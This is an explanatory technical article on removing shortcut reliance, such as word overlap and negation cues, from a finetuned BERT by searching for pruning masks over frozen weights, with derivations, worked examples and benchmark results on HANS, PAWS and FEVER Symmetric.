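# Removing a learned behaviour from a finetuned network with a pruning mask

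## Learned shortcuts, pruning masks and the alternative of retraining

A pruning mask is a table of ones and zeros that marks which weights of a neural network, the numbers it learned in training, to keep and which to remove. Engineers mostly prune networks to make them smaller or faster. Since 2022, researchers have also used masks to remove an unwanted behaviour from a network that already does its task well, without changing the remaining weights. The behaviour may be a reliance on surface clues, a stereotype about gender or race, or a tendency to give harmful answers. The usual alternative is to retrain the network with a different objective.

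### How a finetuned classifier picks up a shortcut

Most of the numbers in a language model are in weight matrices, which are rectangular grids. A layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a weight matrix to get a list of output numbers, and each entry in the matrix sets how strongly one input counts towards one output. The base version of BERT, the Google language model used in most of the early experiments, has 12 stacked blocks with six large matrices in each, and about 109 million weights in all. Pretraining on a large body of text gives these weights their first values, and finetuning then adapts them to one task. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method, which adds a randomly initialised classification layer on top and updates all the weights, old and new, to reduce the error on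 labelled examples.

The task in the running example is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The possible labels are entailment (it follows), contradiction and neutral. The standard English training set, MNLI, has 392,702 labelled pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker had to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

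Crowd workers who write hypotheses in a hurry fall into habits. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is to add "not" or "never". For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about 54% of MNLI's main test set correctly, where always guessing the most common label gives 35%. It also got 67% right on SNLI, an older dataset that crowd workers wrote in the same way. Entailed hypotheses have a different giveaway, since workers often made them by cutting words out of the premise. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) attributes this to saving effort. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses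 use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Negation and word overlap are both shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. They stop predicting the label when the data come from somewhere else. Honda, Oka and colleagues, in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, add that a shortcut must be easy to learn, which is why networks come to rely on it. Like many of these studies, this section uses "bias" to mean reliance on a shortcut, not prejudice.

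The training data contain few counterexamples to either shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the rule "if all the hypothesis words are in the premise, answer entailment" and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network can fit them with a second shortcut about negation. Entailments with a negation word, which contradict the negation shortcut, make up 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in the training split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses.

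A network does not necessarily use a pattern that exists in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether classifiers used such patterns. It used a language model to edit sentence pairs, removing the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. The probability fell for nine of ten candidate patterns in BERT and for six in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

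Newer models still rely on shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test pairs. Systems that answer directly, from a finetuned RoBERTa to current large language models, kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, they kept 14–29%. Memorised test items could explain the gap, so the researchers built 368 new items from text that appeared after 1 September 2026. All eight large language models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on items written without its cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on MNLI and ANLI (43% and 38%), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

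### Three test sets where the shortcut fails

An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because it comes from the same workers, following the same instructions, as the training data. On this in-distribution test, a network that guesses from overlap scores well because overlap still predicts the label. An out-of-distribution test uses data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Three such sets recur in the masking experiments.

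HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, tests whether natural language inference networks rely on word overlap. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, half of them entailments. In every pair the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, so overlap doesn't help predict the label. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer". Other templates test whether a network wrongly accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced") or any complete clause in it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept"). BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where these rules give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for clauses, against a chance level of 50%. It was almost always right on the entailed pairs. An overall HANS score slightly above 50%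 can therefore hide near-total failure on the non-entailed half, so the score on that half is more informative. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, with crowd workers scoring 76% and linguists 97%, but the crowd workers' mistakes were spread evenly across both labels, unlike the networks'.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) does the same for paraphrase detection. Models for this task are usually trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in which two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 QQP pairs with identical words, and just 20% of those were not paraphrases. To produce more pairs that share words but differ in meaning, they swapped words of the same type within a sentence, used a language model to keep the result natural, and asked five people to judge each pair. One example is "Flights from New York to Florida"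 and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERT finetuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from QQP.

The third set concerns fact verification, where a system reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that a BERT that never saw the evidence reached 61.7% accuracy on the FEVER dataset, against 33.3% for guessing. The phrase "did not" is a strong clue: 83% of its occurrences in the training claims go with "refutes", and 90% in the development set, so a model that relies on it also does well on the in-distribution test. To remove such clues, FEVER Symmetric takes a pair such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that he is, and adds a second pair in which both claim and evidence say he is American.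 Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. Each claim then appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes", so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the original data to 58.3% on FEVER Symmetric.

### Retraining with a debiasing loss

Someone who knows the shortcut can write counterexamples and add them to the training data. This works well where it is possible. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs raised BERT's score on PAWS from 33% to 85%. Retraining helps less when nobody has identified the shortcut, and the improvement does not always extend to types of example missing from the training data. When McCoy and his co-authors added HANS-like pairs to the training set but held back one type, entailed passive sentences, BERT scored 0% on that type.

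A debiasing loss changes how much each training example counts without changing the data. Examples that a shortcut already solves count for little, so the network learns mainly from the rest. To estimate how well a shortcut solves each example, the loss relies on a bias model, a deliberately weak classifier trained for this purpose. There are three common methods.

One way to isolate a shortcut is to hide half the input. A network that sees only the hypothesis, or only the claim, can learn only cues in that half that give away the label. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) used a claim-only model to raise BERT's accuracy on the symmetric FEVER test by 9.8 points. This method requires knowing which half to hide.

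The undertrained bias model avoids that. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added an artificial shortcut to MNLI, a digit that usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every example where the digit matched and wrong on almost every one where it did not. BERT therefore learns shortcuts first, and a copy trained on only a tiny sample should know little else. They trained this copy on 2,000 examples for three epochs (passes through the data), because a single pass over 5,000 left it too unsure of its answers to be useful.

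Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead used a deliberately small network, with two layers and 4 million weights. They trained it on all of MNLI without giving it any information about shortcuts in the data. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT. They then read through 1,000 training examples on which the small model was confident and wrong. In 46% of them it had predicted contradiction, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation word. In 51% it had predicted entailment, mostly when the premise and hypothesis shared many words.

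Write $b_j$ for the probability that the bias model gives to label $j$, $p_j$ for the main model's probability, and $c$ for the correct label. The ordinary loss on an example is $-\log p_c$. Example reweighting multiplies it by one minus the bias model's confidence in the right answer:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -(1-b_c)\,\log p_c$$

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales them to sum to one, and takes the loss of the combination:

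$$L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The bias model stays fixed throughout. Only the main model learns, and at test time it works alone.

Suppose all the words of a hypothesis occur in its premise. The bias model gives entailment 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model, partway through training, gives entailment 0.50, neutral 0.30 and contradiction 0.20. The products are 0.45, 0.015 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. What the example costs depends on the correct label (natural logarithms):

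| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (shortcut right) | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Neutral (shortcut wrong) | 1.20 | 1.14 | 3.46 |

With the ordinary loss function, the pair that goes against the shortcut has a loss less than twice that of the other pair. Reweighting raises this ratio to about 16, and product of experts raises it to about 64.

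Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give a reason for the product. Split an input $x$ into its shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. If the two are independent once the label is given, Bayes' rule yields

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

In MNLI the labels are equally common, so $p(c)$ drops out. The bias model supplies the factor for $x^b$, and training pushes the main model towards the other factor. The method can fail when the independence assumption does not hold. In one synthetic test, a second marker showed when the shortcut was unreliable, and the main model learned to cancel out the bias model. It gave 22.5% to the label that the shortcut pointed to, where an unbiased model would give 33%. Reweighting, by contrast, needs at least some examples that the bias model gets wrong, and if the bias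 model's confidence is equally middling on every example, the weights are nearly uniform.

Retraining of this kind improves accuracy where the shortcut fails but lowers it elsewhere. With the too-small bias model and product of experts, Sanh and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailment half of HANS, but it fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailment half and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Honda and colleagues point out that some loss is hard to avoid because the shortcut predicts well in distribution. They consider it a more fundamental problem that in-distribution accuracy does not show how strongly to discourage the shortcut. Researchers therefore end up tuning on out-of-distribution data, which requires knowing the shortcut after all. Clark and colleagues admit that they selected one method's settings on the test set.

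Retraining can be limited to the last layer. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with data balanced for the patterns they had found, and gained up to 12.6 points on HANS. Training with the debiasing losses, however, normally produces a complete new set of weights for each shortcut or strength of correction.

### A mask over fixed weights

The masking approach starts from the finetuned network and keeps its weights. For a weight matrix $W$ and a mask $M$ of the same size, the network computes with

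$$\hat{W} = W \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. For instance:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the inputs 1 and 2, the first output changes from 0.2 to 0.8, and the second stays at 1.1. A mask of all ones leaves the original network unchanged. The mask can delete a weight but cannot shrink it, enlarge it or flip its sign. The hard part is choosing which weights to delete, usually by training a score for each one.

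This example is unstructured pruning, which considers each weight individually. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters, attention heads or layers, so each entry in the mask controls a group of weights. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) describes the practical trade-offs. Unstructured pruning scatters zeros through a matrix without shrinking it, so the network may run no faster without special hardware or software. Removing whole rows or columns leaves a smaller ordinary matrix that runs efficiently on any hardware, but it is harder to remove a large share of the weights this way. For removing a behaviour, pruning individual weights gives finer control.

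Masks over fixed weights came from image recognition. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) taught one unchanged network several tasks by learning a mask for each. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to BERT and related models in 2020. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) used it to remove a learned behaviour. They started with a BERT already finetuned on the task and used a debiasing loss to find which weights to remove.

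They say their approach assumes that the biased behaviour sits in particular weights and that the network can do its task without them. There is some reason to hope that this is right. BERT scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, but separate tests of its grammar suggest that it can tell subject from object, and McCoy and his co-authors doubt that finetuning on MNLI destroyed this ability. If the network still has it, blocking the shortcut might be enough to make the network use it.

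However, word overlap and negation are evidence about whether one sentence follows from another. Clark and colleagues note that shortcuts of this kind involve features essential to the task, which a model cannot simply ignore. The weights that compare the words of two sentences may well serve both the shortcut and proper inference, in which case zeroing them would damage both. Even a successful mask would not prove that the shortcut had its own weights. Zhao and colleagues found that a mask alone can adapt a pretrained model to a new task about as well as finetuning does, so a mask that improves HANS scores may have created a new behaviour from the remaining weights instead of removing the old one.

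## How a mask is searched for while the weights stay frozen

BERT-base has about 85 million weights in its encoder, the stacked blocks between the word embeddings and the classification layer, so there are 2 to the power of 85 million possible masks. Gradient descent, the usual way to adjust millions of numbers at once, changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Mask entries can't be adjusted this way because each must be either 0 or 1. A mask search therefore gives each weight a decimal score, trains the scores by gradient descent, and derives the mask from them.

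Meissner and colleagues took their scoring rule from a method for compressing BERT that Sanh, Wolf and Rush introduced in *Movement Pruning* (2020). Movement pruning trains the weights and the scores together, but the debiasing version freezes the weights and trains only the scores.

### Scores, masks and gradients

Movement pruning gives every weight matrix $W$ a score matrix $S$ of the same size. Each training step begins by turning the scores into a mask $M$, and there are two rules for this. The top-share rule keeps the highest-scoring $v$ per cent of the weights. The threshold rule keeps every weight whose score exceeds a fixed number $\tau$:

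$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_{ij} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top-share rule lets the user set the sparsity directly. Under the threshold rule, sparsity depends on how many scores lie above $\tau$ and can differ between matrices.

The network then makes its predictions with the masked weights. If a layer receives the inputs $x_k$, its $i$-th output is

$$a_i = \sum_k W_{ik}\, M_{ik}\, x_k$$

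Backpropagation works out $\partial L/\partial a_i$, the rate at which the loss $L$ would change if this output rose slightly. Two more factors lead from there to the score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\cdot\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial M_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\partial M_{ij}}{\partial S_{ij}}$$

The middle factor is simply $W_{ij}x_j$. The last one causes trouble. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.51 does nothing to the mask unless the threshold happens to lie in between, so this derivative is zero almost everywhere, and no score would ever move. The straight-through estimator replaces it with 1, as if the mask entry rose in step with the score. That leaves

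$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{ij}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\, W_{ij}\, x_j$$

which is the output gradient times the weight times its input. The optimiser moves the score against this gradient, by an amount that the score learning rate $\alpha$ scales.

The mask entry $M_{ij}$ does not appear in this formula, so a masked weight's score keeps being updated using its input and stored value. If switching the weight back on would reduce the loss on later examples, its score rises and the mask includes it again. The gradient for the weight itself is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} M_{ij} x_j$, which is zero while the weight is masked.

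For a weight that the mask keeps, the score gradient equals the weight's own gradient times the weight. The score therefore rises when the weight and its gradient have opposite signs. Since gradient descent moves a weight against its gradient, this happens when the weight is moving away from zero. The score falls when the weight is moving towards zero. Sanh and colleagues describe the score as an accumulator of movement.

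With a threshold, something must also push scores down, or the mask might keep everything. Movement pruning adds a penalty to the loss:

$$R(S) = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \sigma(S_{ij}), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so lowering any score lowers the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty and produces a sparser network. Penalising the absolute size of the scores gave similar results but was harder to tune.

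A debiasing mask can drop a weight because the weight raises the loss, or because it has so little effect on the loss that the penalty alone removes it. A weight's absence from the subnetwork therefore does not prove that it took part in the shortcut.

### What changes when the weights are frozen

Freezing the weights in movement pruning leaves the score update as it was and drops the weight update. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Pre-trained Language Models Without Fine-Tuning*, write out the result. Leaving aside the starting value and the penalty, the score after $T$ steps is

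$$S_{ij}^{(T)} = -\alpha\, W_{ij} \sum_{t<T} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W'_{ij}}\right)^{(t)}$$

where $W'_{ij} = W_{ij}M_{ij}$ is the value that the network actually uses, either the weight or zero. Because $W_{ij}$ never changes, it stands outside the sum. The sum adds up where training would have pushed the weight at each step, although the weight never moves. For a kept weight, the score rises when the push is away from zero. For a removed weight, whose effective value is zero, it rises when the push is from zero towards the stored value.

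The same quantity also estimates how much the loss would rise without the weight. Removing a kept weight changes its effective value by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by roughly $-W_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial W'_{ij}$. Each step adds this amount, scaled by $\alpha$, to the score, so the score is a running total of these estimates. Which weights survive therefore depends on the loss used in the search, and a debiasing loss can be used to change which ones are kept.

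Magnitude pruning, the most common pruning method, cannot search for a mask while the weights are frozen. It removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and if the weights are fixed, their ranking stays the same whatever the training data or loss. *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (Joniak and Aizawa, 2022) therefore uses movement pruning, with one score for each block of weights. Magnitude pruning adapts poorly to a new task even when the weights are trainable. Sanh and colleagues observed that BERT's weights stay close to their pretrained values during finetuning, so the weights that start small mostly stay small.

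There is also a theoretical argument that the score updates lower the loss. If the top-share rule keeps only one weight and an update replaces weight A with weight B, then B's score must have risen more than A's. This means that the product of output gradient, weight and input is lower for B than for A. These products also estimate how much each weight contributes to the loss, so the swap should reduce it. Sanh and colleagues extend this argument to any number of swaps and to the threshold rule. They adapted it from a proof for networks with fixed weights, so it also covers the frozen case. The argument is first-order, meaning it assumes that the loss changes linearly from one mask to the next.

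Jiang and colleagues found that freezing the weights improved accuracy. They started from a pretrained BERT, froze everything including the classification layer, and adapted the network to the task with the mask alone. With 10% of the encoder weights left, their version with the top-share rule scored 82.0% on MNLI, against 79.3% for movement pruning with trainable weights and the same rule. With 3% left, the scores were 80.6% and 76.1%.

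These gains depend partly on a score penalty that Jiang and colleagues added to the top-share rule. Without the penalty, the frozen version's accuracy was 80.1% with 10% of the weights left and 69.2% with 3%, and the second figure is well below that of ordinary movement pruning. Since the top-share rule already fixes the sparsity, the penalty instead helps keep the mask changing. By the end of pruning nearly all scores are negative, and in that range the sigmoid is steeper for higher scores, so the penalty lowers the scores of kept weights faster than those of removed ones.

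Light pruning matters more than heavy pruning for removing a behaviour, because the network must still do its task. Sanh and colleagues report that magnitude pruning beats ordinary movement pruning when more than 70% of the weights remain. Movement pruning does better at this level when the weights stay frozen. With 80% of the encoder left, the top-share mask of Jiang and colleagues reached 84.8% on MNLI, slightly above the 84.5% of a fully finetuned BERT.

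### A unit with two weights

A single unit with two inputs can show the whole mechanism. The first input carries genuine evidence and has weight 1, and the second carries a shortcut and has weight 2. Each weight has a mask score that starts at 0.5. The threshold is 0.2, the learning rate for the scores is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error.

On an example where the shortcut misleads, the inputs are 1 and −1 and the target is 1. The unit computes $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot(-1) = -1$. For this loss, the output gradient is the output minus the target, here −2. The rest follows from the formula:

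| | Genuine input | Shortcut input |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 |
| Input | 1 | −1 |
| Score gradient | −2 · 1 · 1 = −2 | −2 · 2 · (−1) = 4 |
| Score before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 |

The shortcut's score is now below the threshold, so the mask removes its weight and the output becomes 1, which is correct. Both weights still have their old values, 1 and 2, so without the mask the output would be −1 again.

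Ordinary training with the same learning rate would have changed the weights to 1.2 and 1.8 and the output to −0.6, a small step in the right direction. The mask doesn't change the output until a score crosses the threshold, and then the output jumps. The first-order estimate of the effect of such a jump can be rough. Based on the gradient, removing the shortcut weight should cut the loss by 4, but the loss falls by only 2, from 2 to 0. If magnitude pruning had been used to remove one of the two weights, it would have removed the genuine one because it is smaller.

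The next example may undo the change. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the target is 3, which the original unit outputs by using the shortcut. With the shortcut masked, the output is 1 and the output gradient is again −2. The scores rise to 0.9 and 0.5, and the shortcut weight returns. In MNLI the shortcut usually predicts the label, so most examples are of this kind, and an ordinary loss keeps restoring such weights.

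Reweighting counteracts this. If a bias model gives 90% probability to the right answer on the second example, the loss on that example is multiplied by 0.1, and the output gradient shrinks to −0.2. The scores then rise to 0.72 and 0.14, and the shortcut weight stays masked.

The example leaves out the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty alone would lower a weight's mask score from 0.5 to the threshold in about 124 steps.

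### The 2022 recipe

Meissner and colleagues combined these parts as follows for natural language inference:

1. Finetune BERT-base on MNLI in the ordinary way, with a learning rate of 0.00003 and batches of 32 examples.
2. Train a bias model, either undertrained (2,000 examples, five epochs) or too small (two layers, the whole training set, three epochs). Record its probability $b_c$ for the correct label of each training example.
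3. Freeze the finetuned network and attach a score to every single weight in the encoder's matrices. Leave out the word embeddings and the classification layer.
4. For each batch of 128 examples, derive the mask from the scores with the threshold rule and run the masked network. Multiply each example's loss by $1-b_c$, add the score penalty, and update the scores with a learning rate of 0.1.
5. After 12 epochs, store the mask and discard the scores.

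Meissner and colleagues call the debiasing loss "focal loss" in the main text but identify it as sample reweighting in an appendix. One mask, aimed at clues in the hypothesis, uses product of experts instead. They used five epochs for the undertrained bias model. Utama and colleagues had reported three, but their code used five, and Meissner and colleagues confirmed that five worked better. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds, retraining the base network, the bias model and the mask each time.

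The score learning rate is more than 3,000 times the rate for ordinary finetuning. A tiny change to a weight affects the output immediately, whereas a change to a score has no effect until the score reaches the threshold. The step size therefore has to be judged relative to the distance between the starting scores and the threshold.

The closest precedent for the recipe is Zhao and colleagues' work on masking pretrained networks, which also used a threshold and the straight-through estimator. They drew the starting scores at random, so some weights were already removed at the first step, and they varied how many. Removing 3–10% of the weights at the start generally worked well. Removing 95% discarded most of what the network had learned in pretraining. Removing only 1% also hurt performance, and they suggest that an almost complete network leaves the search too little room to adapt. A finetuned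 network needs less adapting, so the 1% result may not carry over to debiasing.

Zhao and colleagues also left the word embeddings, about 21% of BERT-base's weights, unmasked. They believed the embeddings already encode general word meanings that any task needs.

### What the search costs

The finished mask needs only one bit per weight, but finding it takes a full training run. Twelve passes over MNLI in batches of 128 come to about 36,800 updates, each with a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. Meissner and colleagues call the long training time an important limitation. They found that they had to train for 12 epochs, as Sanh and colleagues did, and they hope that later work can cut this drastically. Removing another shortcut, or changing the strength of the correction, requires a new search. Methods that score the weights in a single pass over some examples, without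 training, avoid most of this computation.

The search also takes extra memory, because each weight has a real-valued score, each score has a gradient, and the optimiser stores further numbers for each score. The Adam optimiser, for example, keeps two running averages per trainable number. At four bytes per number, BERT's 85 million encoder weights take up 340 megabytes. The scores, their gradients and Adam's averages add four times as much, for a total of 1.7 gigabytes before counting the activations. By the same count, finetuning the weights directly takes about 1.4 gigabytes, because it needs no scores. Ordinary movement pruning trains both weights and scores, and needs about 2.7 gigabytes. Jiang and colleagues are right that freezing the weights halves the trainable numbers, from 170 million to 85 million, but only in comparison with movement pruning, not finetuning.

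A mask search uses less memory than finetuning if it scores only part of the network or stores the frozen weights at lower precision. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured peak memory on an image-and-text model built around a language model with half a billion weights. Full finetuning peaked at 61.2 gigabytes, training scores for 73% of the parameters at 55.1, and training scores for the attention matrices alone (9% of the parameters) at 38.1. The first saving is modest partly because the score formula needs every layer's inputs, so the activations have to stay in memory even though the weights are frozen.

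### Other ways to train a mask

The straight-through estimator uses a true mask of zeros and ones in the forward pass and a convenient fiction in the backward pass. Other methods make the mask itself smooth during training, so that the gradient is exact, and harden it later. The main options differ in three respects:

| Method | Control over sparsity | Random noise during training | Gap between training mask and final mask |
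|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with straight-through gradient | Indirect, through the penalty | None | None |
| Top share with straight-through gradient | Exact, fixed in advance | None | None |
| Random relaxation with L0 penalty | Indirect, through the penalty | A new draw at every step | Some entries lie between 0 and 1 |
| Sharpened sigmoid | Indirect or left to training | None | Shrinks as the sigmoid steepens |

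**Random relaxation.** Here the score sets the odds that a weight stays, and each training step draws a fresh mask. In the version that Sanh and colleagues compared with theirs, the draw starts from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar{s}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + S_{ij}}{b}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\ (r-l)\,\bar{s}_{ij} + l)\bigr)$$

The constant $b$ sets how sharply the values cluster near 0 and 1. The constants $l$, slightly below 0, and $r$, slightly above 1, stretch the range, and any value that lands below 0 or above 1 is clipped to 0 or 1. With $l=-0.1$ and $r=1.1$, a draw of $\bar{s}=0.05$ stretches to −0.04 and becomes exactly 0, a draw of 0.95 becomes exactly 1, and a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The L0 penalty is the expected number of nonzero entries, which has a formula that gradient descent can reduce directly.

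The score gradient has the same form as in movement pruning, with one extra factor that is zero whenever the cut-off applies. If a random draw switches a weight off completely, the loss does not update that weight's score until a later draw avoids the cut-off. The straight-through rule would have updated the score at that step. After training, the method drops the noise and computes a fixed mask from the scores.

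*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) uses a related scheme that gives each weight a probability of being kept or dropped. During training, it samples a mask from these probabilities and exponentially lowers a temperature, which pushes the sampled values closer to a definite keep or drop. At test time, it applies a hard mask.

The noise lets the search try many masks, but it brought no clear gain in accuracy on BERT. With 3% of the encoder weights left, Sanh and colleagues measured 75.1% on MNLI for the L0 method, 76.1% for movement pruning with the top-share rule and 79.0% with a threshold. On the Quora paraphrase task, the L0 method beat the top-share rule, 86.5% to 85.6%, but the threshold was again ahead at 89.3%. These experiments tested compression, so they are weak evidence of which method would best find a shortcut.

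Deletion Tuning, the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adapts language models by removing weights. During training, it multiplies each frozen weight by $\sigma(\alpha_t G_{ij})$, where $G_{ij}$ is the weight's score and $\alpha_t$ is a sharpness that rises from 1,000 to 10,000 in most of the paper's reinforcement-learning runs. With that schedule, a score of 0.001 gives a mask value of 0.73 at the start and 0.99995 at the end. For evaluation, the method keeps the weights with positive scores and sets the rest to zero. By the end of training, switching from the soft sigmoid mask to this hard one changed accuracy by at most 0.08 points.

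The search has no preset target for sparsity, so training determines how many weights the mask removes. It takes less memory than full finetuning because it scores only one matrix per block, but more than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices.

A steep sigmoid is almost flat except near zero, so a score far from the boundary between keeping and pruning a weight gets almost no gradient. The starting scores matter for this reason, and Lu and colleagues set them with a one-pass importance measure. *Layerwise Progressive Freezing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Functions that harden gradually keep the forward and backward passes consistent, but training can become sensitive as they harden.

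Zhang and colleagues also tried a sigmoid that never sharpens, so each mask value can end up anywhere between 0 and 1. With the settings for their smallest model, every value starts at about 0.95, which slightly weakens every connection from the first step. Such a mask can shrink a weight without removing it, but storing it takes more than one bit per weight.

The top-share rule removes exactly the number of weights the user asks for. Searches usually approach that number gradually. Jiang and colleagues raise the sparsity along a curve that reaches seven-eighths of the target halfway through the pruning phase. Scores can be ranked within each matrix or across the whole network. In their experiments, ranking all 85 million scores together more than doubled training time and gave lower accuracy at high sparsity than ranking within each matrix. Training with the threshold rule did not converge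 in their setting, which they attribute to the difficulty of controlling sparsity. Meissner and colleagues got the threshold rule to work, starting from a network that had already learned its task.

Setting the exact share of weights to remove is useful only if the user knows the right share. Zhang and colleagues trained hard masks of this kind on the same small model and tested it on GQA, a set of questions about images. Accuracy was 56.1% with 0.01% of the weights removed, 59.1% with 0.05%, and 53.0% with 0.1%. They had found the 0.05% value by first training a soft mask and counting its near-zero entries.

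Their rule also differs from movement pruning in a way that could matter for removing a behaviour. It removes the weights whose scores have the smallest absolute value, so a weight that training has pushed to a strongly negative score would stay in the network. The two rules agree as long as all scores are positive. Sanh and colleagues show that their guarantee of a falling loss does not hold for absolute scores.

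In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) avoid both the penalty and the fixed share. They wanted to rank a network's components by their importance for an output, and they argue that earlier trained masks are unstable, take a lot of work to tune and need a new run for every sparsity. Their mask is $\sigma(S_{ij} + c)$, where a numerical search picks the constant $c$ so that all entries add up to a budget $k$. For the example scores above, 0.7 and 0.1, and a budget of one weight, $c$ is −0.4 and the mask values are 0.57 and 0.43. Each training step uses a different random budget, so the scores settle into an order that works across budgets, and the user can choose the sparsity afterwards without retraining. Arora and colleagues estimate that training separate masks for each sparsity with two older methods takes about 50 times as much compute.

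A debiasing mask still requires someone to choose a point in that order, just as they would choose $\lambda$ or the share to remove. The tuning problem that Honda and colleagues raised about debiasing losses applies here too.

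## Removing shortcuts from a finetuned BERT

Meissner and colleagues tried their masks on natural language inference, paraphrase detection and fact verification. For each task, they finetuned BERT-base in the ordinary way and searched for a mask. They then compared the masked network with a BERT retrained using the same debiasing loss and the same kind of bias model. If deleting weights works as well as learning new ones, the two should score about the same on tests where the shortcut fails.

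The training sets were MNLI, QQP and FEVER, and the matching out-of-distribution test sets were HANS, PAWS and FEVER Symmetric. As in the MNLI recipe, the bias model was either undertrained or too small, but for QQP and FEVER the undertrained version used only 500 training examples.

### Scores on the three tasks

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. The negation set contains entailed MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. A network that relies on word overlap misclassifies the PAWS non-paraphrases.

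| Network | MNLI | QQP | FEVER | HANS | Negation set | PAWS | PAWS non-paraphrases | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned BERT | 84.38 | 92.07 | 85.67 | 61.97 | 78.47 | 44.28 | 23.37 | 64.08 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.15 | 90.91 | 84.71 | 64.16 | 77.87 | 37.61 | 16.38 | 63.26 |
| Retrained, undertrained bias model | 81.02 | – | 86.54 | 67.06 | 74.82 | – | – | 65.06 |
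| Retrained, small bias model | 83.03 | 88.79 | 85.70 | 67.75 | 72.36 | 43.50 | 27.16 | 65.79 |
| Mask, undertrained bias model | 81.85 | – | 84.55 | 68.69 | 75.58 | – | – | 64.85 |
| Mask, small bias model | 82.24 | 89.61 | 84.96 | 67.86 | 73.95 | 44.34 | 28.56 | 63.37 |
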